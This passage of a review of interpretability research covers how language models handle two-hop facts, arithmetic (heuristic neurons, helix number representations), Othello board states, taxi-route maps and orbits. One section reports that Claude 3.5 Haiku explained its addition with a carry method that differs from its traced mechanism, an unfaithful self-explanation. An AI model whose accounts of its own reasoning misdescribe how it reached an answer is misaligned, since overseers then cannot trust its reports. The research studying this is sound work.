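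These models don't always show a bridge when they answer correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, examined questions that a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters answered correctly. When the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the logit lens clearly showed the English opposite first. But the director did not appear at all when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. Across tasks, the presence of an intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22).

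The model tended to skip the intermediate answer on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the question's embedding roughly gave the answer's vector. That suggests a direct association between question and answer, although the experiment didn't test how well either this or the two-step mechanism handles new facts. So a model that skips the intermediate answer may still answer ordinary questions well. Skipping it may matter only when the facts change, as it did for the fake-grokked models.

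Entities also appear in a less reliable order in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest layer at which they could decode each entity in questions of up to four steps. For the four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They saw no such reversal in two-step questions. A researcher who expected every bridge entity to appear in order would therefore wrongly conclude that some correct answers involved no intermediate facts.

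In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models learned the facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was no better than chance.

The models did better when only one of the two facts was new. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. In this example the new fact comes first, which is also the order that worked for He and colleagues.

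Balesni and colleagues also tried to store the facts in the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still could not combine them. If the wrong order had been the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly even without this intervention, because some facts would have been in the right order by chance. Wang and colleagues' explanation fits their small transformers well, but in a pretrained model, storing a fact in a later layer is evidently not enough to make it usable as a second step.

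## Arithmetic in pretrained language models

Two-step questions about facts are hard to study because researchers rarely know which facts a pretrained model has stored, or where. Arithmetic avoids some of this difficulty, because a rule gives every answer and researchers can test a model on every sum in a chosen range. But a language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else in it, so it may not learn anything as simple as the rotation algorithm in the small modular addition networks.

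### The circuit for 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024. With numbers from 0 to 300, this model gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. It treats every number up to 999 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long and the model has to produce 158 in one step.

The researchers used activation patching on every attention head and MLP at every position. Very few heads mattered. Three of them served all four arithmetic operations, and each copied information about one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the position of the equals sign. Before that, the MLP in the first layer adds numerical details to each number. One of its neurons, for example, responds to numbers ending in 8. Probes could read the answer reliably only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward, so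 the MLPs in the later layers probably produce it.

The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, with the highest for subtraction (0.98) and the lowest for multiplication (0.90). Multiplication also needed 20 attention heads, while the other operations needed six. The researchers patched individual neurons in the 16 later layers and found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 neurons for each operation. The neurons shared by two operations made up about 54% of the two sets combined, so the model doesn't use one set of neurons for all arithmetic.

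### What the neurons respond to

Three of the neurons that are active for 226 − 68 show how this works. One is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another is active when the result ends in 8. A third depends only on the second number and is active when that number's remainder after division by 50 is between 5 and 25 (for 68, the remainder is 18). Neurons that depend on only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of promoting answers directly.

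The range and the last digit leave three candidates: 158, 168 and 178. Neurons with other ranges and remainders have to separate them. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 only slightly, and the model gives the right answer because the small increases add up.

To check whether most of the neurons work like this, Nikankin and colleagues listed the kinds of pattern they had seen: ranges, remainders, digit patterns (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units), pairs of identical numbers and, for division, small sets of unrelated results. A program then compared each neuron with each pattern. If a pattern covered 500 problems, for example, the program took the 500 problems on which the neuron was most active, or did most to promote the right answer, and counted how many fitted the pattern. The neuron matched if at least 60% did. The program matched 91% of the top neurons to at least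 one pattern.

The standard is fairly lenient, since up to 40% of the problems that activate a neuron most strongly can fall outside the pattern it is labeled with. The researchers also compiled the list of patterns by inspecting neurons, and they acknowledge that it reflects what people find easy to recognize. The 91% figure is good evidence that these neurons respond most strongly to recognizable patterns, but it doesn't show that the labels describe them exactly.

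### Removing the heuristics

If the labels are roughly right, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly affect the problems that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by zeroing the neurons for one heuristic at a time. They gave the model 100 problems that fitted the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it normally answers correctly. The table shows the accuracy for each operation, averaged over all its heuristics.

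| Operation | Accuracy on problems that fit the removed heuristic | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

Accuracy fell most on problems that share a range or a last digit, as expected if the model uses a bag of heuristics. Deleting entries from a lookup table would not produce this pattern, and deleting an essential step of a single procedure should cause failures on nearly all problems. Accuracy on the other problems also fell somewhat, so the neurons do more than their labels describe.

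The model still solved most of the problems that matched the removed heuristic. One reason is that several other heuristics support each answer. Another is that some neurons fail to respond to problems they should respond to, so removing them has no effect on those problems.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they removed neurons from several heuristics that matched a given problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not match. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the matching heuristics left almost no correct answers. This is stronger evidence than the labels alone, because the researchers predicted which neurons would matter using only the numbers in the problem and its correct answer.

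They also looked at whether the model fails because it has too few heuristics for some problems or because its heuristics don't promote the right answer strongly enough. They compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which is evidence against a shortage. But the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower, which suggests weak promotion, although the difference was small. Weak promotion also explains little, because a model gets a problem wrong precisely when the right answer's logit is too low compared with another's. It doesn't explain why the neurons promote some answers less than others.

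Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia checkpoints from step 23,000, when the model was first reasonably good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and the checkpoints show no sign of an earlier table that the heuristics replaced. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would remain to the end of training provided an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The modular addition networks, by contrast, memorized first and switched to the rule later.

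The researchers conclude that the models use neither memorization nor a robust algorithm. No neuron stores the answer to 226 − 68, because each one serves many problems. But the heuristics are memorized rules that apply in no particular order, and together they don't give perfect accuracy. The imperfect accuracy is weaker evidence against an algorithm than the lack of order, because a general procedure also makes mistakes if its steps are imprecise.

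### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of starting with neurons, they started with the vectors that represent numbers. They propose that the vector for a number *a* has the form

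$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C converts these nine values into a vector of the model's own size. The first value grows steadily with *a* while the others go around in circles, so with a single period the numbers would lie along a helix, like points on a spring. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

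A model can add two numbers in this form by adding their angles, much as the Clock algorithm does for modular addition. The table shows the angles for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

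The extra circles, like the extra frequencies in modular addition, let the model tolerate larger errors. On the circle with period 100, 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95, but on the circle with period 10 they are 36° away. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this may be why the models don't rely on the steadily growing value alone. Their simulation of addition along a straight line fitted to GPT-J's number vectors got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

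The researchers used activation patching to test whether GPT-J depends on the helix. They ran the model on a sum with the first number changed, then inserted a vector for the original number and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The model's own activation for the original number raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. The nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A nine-value summary from principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect.

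The helix also worked for numbers that the researchers had left out when fitting it. If the model had given each number an arbitrary code, a helix fitted to the vectors for some numbers would not have worked for the rest.

The helix was 95% as effective as the real activation for subtracting 23 (7.05 against 7.45), but only 66% as effective for multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 7.86), where it also did worse than the nine-value summary. The models probably also represent numbers in other ways, which they use for other operations.

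### Following the sum through GPT-J

GPT-J adds in three main stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into logits for the answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a formula to the input of each of these 4,587 neurons, using waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* with the same four periods. When they replaced the neurons' real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. That is good evidence that the periods matter, but the fit is a long description of the computation. It uses 27 adjustable values per neuron, or about 124,000 in all, while a complete table of sums for numbers from 0 to 99 has only 10,000 entries.

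The middle stage is also partly unexplained. Its inputs and outputs have the form the Clock requires, and the researchers suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they could not isolate that calculation. The Pizza algorithm, or a set of stored patterns, might produce the same helix for the sum. The researchers accept that the models might use the Clock alongside other methods.

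The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified algorithms. Most of the evidence for heuristics comes from Llama 3 8B, a close relative. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between models, although Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for GPT-J.

When GPT-J gave a wrong sum, the answer was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Failing to carry does not explain the low answers, because they were no more common when the last digits added up to ten or more. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer also score highly. A bag of heuristics could produce the same mistakes if the neurons for the last digit were right but those for the range were too imprecise. A table of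 separate sums is harder to reconcile with these mistakes, because nothing about a faulty entry would make it wrong by exactly ten.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of units called *features* that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then followed which features activated which others as the model answered "36+59=".

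The features formed two main paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give the right answer, 95, which is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then suppressed individual features to test this. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. This supports the idea of separate paths. But when they suppressed the feature for the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers don't fully understand the path for the last digit.

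The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts without an addition sign. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, for example, it helped the model predict the year of publication, because the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses a single stored digit sum for many tasks.

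When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it gave a different method, the schoolbook procedure of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of a *latent shortcut*, in which a model's written reasoning leaves out part of what produced the answer. The paper classifies such reasoning as "lossy, not false". A reader cannot detect the omission from the text, because the explanation is coherent and leads to the right answer.

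The model's explanation includes 6 + 9, the sum that one of its lookup features handles, although Barez and colleagues emphasize that the model left those features out. The mismatch is clearer in the tens digit, where the explanation describes a carry but the traced path uses an estimate of the sum's size. A model learns to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and nothing in that training requires the description to match how the model adds. The model gave its explanation after it had answered, so the example doesn't show what happens when a model writes out the steps first and can use them.

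### A small table inside a larger procedure

People also memorize the sums of single digits. These sums are part of an algorithm, as memorized products are in schoolbook multiplication, because the same 100 entries work for every column of any addition problem. The digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are partly general in the same way, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, however large they are.

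If the traced paths are complete, the model lacks a similarly general way to find the other digits. A child can add 3,036 and 4,059 without learning new facts, because carrying reuses the same table in the next column. A model that estimates size from learned ranges needs ranges that cover these larger numbers. Under the definitions used here, the digit table could be part of a general algorithm, but the size estimate looks more like a bag of heuristics. The traced problem has only two-digit numbers, so it cannot show how far either part extends.

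Simple neurons also have a limitation that makes some kind of intermediate step necessary. Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of one quantity that depends on the first number, f, and another that depends on the second, g. Then

$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

If a neuron adds a separate contribution from each digit and is active when the total is positive, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. When the first two totals are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive too. A neuron that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no such neuron can respond to every sum of 5 and to nothing else. The network needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular pairs of digits or the products of waves that the Clock algorithm uses. A stored table of digit pairs can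 therefore be part of an algorithm for addition rather than a substitute for one.

The Llama 3 models are less restricted because their MLPs multiply two such inputs together. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this difference may be why their account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well.

The helix and the heuristics overlap considerably. A neuron that tracks the sum's position on the circle with period 10 is most active for sums ending in a particular digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder heuristic. A neuron that tracks the circle with period 100 would look like a range heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use such waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. The Anthropic researchers likewise found important features that a few waves describe poorly, including one for sums that begin with 9.

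The two accounts still differ on whether the neurons form one coordinated procedure. *Language Models Compare Quantities* is a natural place to look for an answer, since it tests similar ideas on a related task.

The methods in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) cannot rule out exact computation, although the title names only heuristics. The paper allows that both may coexist in one model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also leaves open whether a unified account exists.

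### One adder for numbers, months and hours

The best evidence for a coordinated procedure comes from questions that don't look like arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model could easily have memorized the answers, since a table covering every starting month and every step from one to twelve months would have only 144 entries. The model also represents the months in a circle, so it could in principle have moved six steps around the circle instead.

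When asked which month comes six months after August, the model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues took the relevant part of the activations from "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Conversely, inserting activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. This worked for over 60% of the questions about months. The inserted activations also distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, although both stand for March.

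The test also helps locate mistakes. The model often fails on questions such as what comes twenty months after October. In 63% of the interventions that used questions it had answered wrongly, the inserted activations still produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, carry out the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They form clusters that each compute the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Individually, these neurons resemble heuristics for remainders, but together they build a single representation of the sum that later layers use in different ways. This largely reconciles the two accounts for small sums, though it doesn't show that the same neurons can handle large ones.

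The periods are probably not the whole mechanism. The researchers changed the model's answers by adjusting only the waves, for instance changing its answer to "four months after March" from July to June. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal strength, which suggests that other information still supported the original answer.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the same kind of reuse across equations, Python code and word problems. Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of multiplications written as equations, 96.9% written as code and 65.3% written as word problems. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, and removing them reduced performance in each.

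Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit.

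The repairs are less informative than the percentages suggest, because copying the activations may simply have copied the answer. The copied neurons are the ones that promote the answer, and their activations came from a run that had answered correctly on the same numbers. The experiment shows that the failed runs could use those activations, but it doesn't show what went wrong earlier. The heuristic labels were less stable than the neurons. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats.

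### How the model splits numbers into tokens

All of these findings depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. When computing 226 − 68, Llama 3 reads 226 as one token and can produce the answer, 158, as one token. Google's Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into single digits, so it has to write the 1 of 158 before the 5 and the 8. To get that 1 right, it must already have accounted for borrowing from the hundreds, because 68 is larger than 26. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people use for arithmetic also depend on separating digits, and that a similar analysis of a single-digit model might lead to different conclusions.

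*Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports this with models trained on addition from scratch. When an answer spanned several tokens, the models had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000 and developed circular representations of numbers. When the answer fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and whether circles appeared depended on the *optimizer*, the method that adjusts the weights during training. So two models can have the same design and learn the same sums but represent numbers differently.

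Longer sums also produce different mistakes. *Close enough?* (2026) describes Wen and colleagues' account of errors in sums of ten-digit numbers, which tend to be off by one. In this account, the model has an internal signal for the carry, and noise sometimes pushes that signal across the boundary between one digit and the next. GPT-J's errors of ten in two-digit sums were unrelated to carrying, so evidence about how a model adds short numbers may not apply to long ones.

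The 2026 studies by Feucht et al. and Naganna et al. use Llama 3 models, which, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024. Newer models may add differently, especially if they split numbers into tokens another way.

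## Board games and street maps: when a probe suggests a model of the world

An arithmetic prompt contains everything a model needs to find the answer, but a list of moves in a board game doesn't state where each piece now stands, and a player has to know that to continue the game legally. Researchers call an internal representation of such a hidden situation, and of how it changes, a *world model*. A network with a world model should cope with unusual games, while one that has stored common sequences of moves may not.

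### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs then change color, so the disc on a square can change color many times in one game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network was given no information about the grid of squares or the colors of the discs. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained a copy on games that never opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%. The network therefore can't have memorized whole games, although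 patterns that cover a few squares could carry over from the other openings.

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe was wrong on at least 20% of squares, while a small neural network used as a probe was wrong on 1.7%. The same kind of neural network probe was wrong on about 26% when it read the activations of an untrained transformer, so it was not simply working out the board by itself.

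They also tested whether Othello-GPT uses this information. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different color, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

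The linear probe had failed because it was trained to distinguish black discs from white ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so the direction that means black on one turn means white on the next. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding one of its vectors to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier edits had.

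But the network sometimes seems to compute the legal moves without first working out the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common toward the end. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a cruder rule might be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has several circuits for computing legal moves.

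Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board from all of them with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it more likely that models trained on Othello reliably represent the board, but it doesn't explain how they compute it from the moves.

### One neuron's rule

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't work through the moves one at a time this way, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. In a 2024 forum post, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager investigated what it does instead.

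The researchers described one neuron in detail. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron shifts the network's internal board toward showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is correct when the disc on A4 traps discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4, because all four then belong to the player who just moved, now the opponent. The researchers also traced how the network checks whether B4 is occupied. Attention heads carry information about whether B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, and if it doesn't, a neuron in the first layer suppresses the rule.

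The rule ignores the colors of the discs. If A4 traps discs only along its column, a disc on B4 may belong to the next player, but the neuron pushes the model toward treating it as the opponent's anyway. Later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule also applies only to these squares, whereas a general procedure for trapping discs would work the same way in every row.

The post reports similar specialization in how the network finds legal moves on a given board, the second half of its job. The board has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two opposing discs and one of the player's own. For 75% of these patterns, the researchers found a neuron in the middle-to-late layers that detects the pattern almost perfectly, usually along with other patterns that allow the same move. Other neurons respond to the move number, which helps because corners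 are never legal at the start.

This resembles the heuristic neurons in arithmetic. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses only a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested such rules by trying to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then removed the neurons for one line pattern at a time. On squares away from the center, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% of those where a different pattern did. The neurons are thus fairly specific to their pattern, but in most positions removing them did not eliminate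 the move, so the rules found so far are only part of the mechanism.

### Taxi routes and two stricter tests

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for world models by testing behavior instead. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after street lengths were altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn. The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

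Making legal next moves is weak evidence that a network has a world model, as the researchers show with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

They therefore proposed two tests that look at longer continuations. In the taxi task, a *state* is the current intersection together with the destination.

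The *compression* test uses pairs of routes that lead to the same state, so the same continuations are possible after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then check that the model gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. The model fails on that pair if even one turn does not meet this threshold.

The *distinction* test takes two different states. Let D be the set of continuations that are possible from the first state but not from the second, and let B contain only the shortest of these, which stop at the first turn that separates the two states. Both sets have a true version, taken from the map, and a version according to the model. The test then measures

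$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{map}} \cap D_{\text{model}}|}{|B_{\text{map}}|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_{\text{model}} \cap D_{\text{map}}|}{|B_{\text{model}}|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model recognizes, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

The researchers also added detours, replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. A route to the destination always remained.

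| | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
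| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first two models rarely recovered from more than a few wrong turns, even though the probe results suggested that they tracked the taxi's location and could recover. The probe showed that their activations contained the location, but not that the models would use it consistently when choosing turns. The random-walk model did far better, perhaps because it was trained on more varied routes, although it was also trained on about 30 times as many rides as the shortest-route model.

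Even the random-walk model failed half of the compression tests. When the detours were the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability, the share of its routes that were valid fell to 51% at a 75% detour rate. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the model's routes, keeping real streets wherever possible and adding a false one only when a route required it. Some streets on this map were labeled northwest but ran east, and others would need flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, those routes produced a much more accurate map. They concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

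### Looking for the map inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and came to the opposite conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they replaced the taxi's encoded position with an intersection next to its destination, the model usually output the turn that would complete the ride from there. This worked in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could check.

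Researchers tested for streets by inserting an intersection into the activations, giving the model a direction, and checking which intersections became more active next. The correct one ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for intersections, but an incoherent map would not produce these results.

The researchers trace the illegal turns to the way the model stores positions. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a 1,600-dimensional space, and most of the variation falls within 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. On ordinary rides, the signal for the true position is strong enough for the model to choose legal turns. After many moves with the destination still far away, a situation that is rare in training, that signal weakens and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The model then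 chooses a turn that would be legal at that intersection. Strengthening the true signal or removing the noise made illegal turns much less likely.

Beckmann and colleagues also reran the compression test. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the activations after both routes showed the same, correct intersection, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures came later, during long continuations. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

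The behavioral tests correctly showed that the model is unreliable on detours, but the explanation for this was probably wrong. The model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. This matters for repairs because a model with a bad map would need to relearn the streets. The shortest-route models failed much sooner, though, and the random-walk model's good map is no evidence that they have one too.

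The stored streets are a lookup table that a general procedure can use, like the memorized digit sums in schoolbook addition. The map in this task has 9,846 streets, while a table with a separate answer for every pair of intersection and destination would need about 21 million entries.

The training objective also affects the results. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), models trained to predict several turns at once did better on the compression test than models trained to predict one at a time.

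### When local rules are enough

Vafa and colleagues gave the same tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. It produced legal games at least 96% of the time, even when the researchers replaced half of its moves. The other version, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 championship games, scored 0.00 for compression. Replacing 1% of its moves at random reduced its share of legal games from 100% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 5%. Yet the probes of Li and colleagues had recovered the contents of more than 90% of the squares from this version too.

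The forum post found narrow local rules in the same version that passed, so a bag of heuristics can be good enough, at least in a game with a small board. A move in Othello is legal exactly when one of the 1,036 line patterns is present, so a network that detects all of them applies the complete rule. Using separate neurons for separate squares may also be close to the best a network of this shape can do, because it has to check every square at once and starts with no information about which squares are neighbors.

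This defense works less well for the first half of the job, computing the board, because rules such as the one for A4 are sometimes wrong and need other rules to correct them. Some errors get through. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves grew during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. They did not trace these errors to particular neurons, so it isn't clear whether faulty rules cause them.

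Networks do much worse at chess, which has more complicated rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and had each play against an opponent that chose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 made at least one illegal move. A network trained in the standard way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent, and in 67% against one that moved at random.

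Balogh and Jelasity also fitted a board probe to each network and tried an opponent that chose the moves on which the probe was most wrong. This attack should have worked well if the network relied on the board that the probe reads. Against the same network, it succeeded in only 54% of games, less often than random moves did. They conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in choosing the next move. Othello-GPT had passed this kind of check, since editing its internal board changed its moves.

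### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion has simpler laws than chess, but a network can predict it without using them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then asked whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and distance:

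$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Despite its name, the *inductive bias probe* is a behavioral test. Researchers train the network a little further on small sets of examples from a new task and see how it generalizes to other inputs. A network that represents masses, positions and velocities should treat two planets alike when these quantities are alike, but this network often didn't.

The researchers also trained the model to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems produced a different, meaningless formula, such as one in which force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

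Othello networks also did poorly on new tasks. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. It seems to have kept the distinctions it needed for its original task and represented others less clearly. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

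However, a network can predict an orbit without calculating forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and fitting an ellipse works for any planet that moves around a single sun. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found signs of both ellipse fitting and force calculation in transformers trained on a simplified version of the task. When a transformer received 100 earlier positions as input, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, probes recovered the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse. The transformer that received 100 positions made better predictions.

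They also found a more basic problem in the original network. Its tokenization divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighboring tokens were close together in space. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors only roughly (R² of 0.86), and without accurate positions the network could hardly compute a distance. The failure to find Newton's law may therefore reflect how the researchers presented the data more than limits on what transformers can learn.

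The new evidence for forces has a weakness of its own, because it comes from probes. Over a short time step, the force on a planet is roughly proportional to

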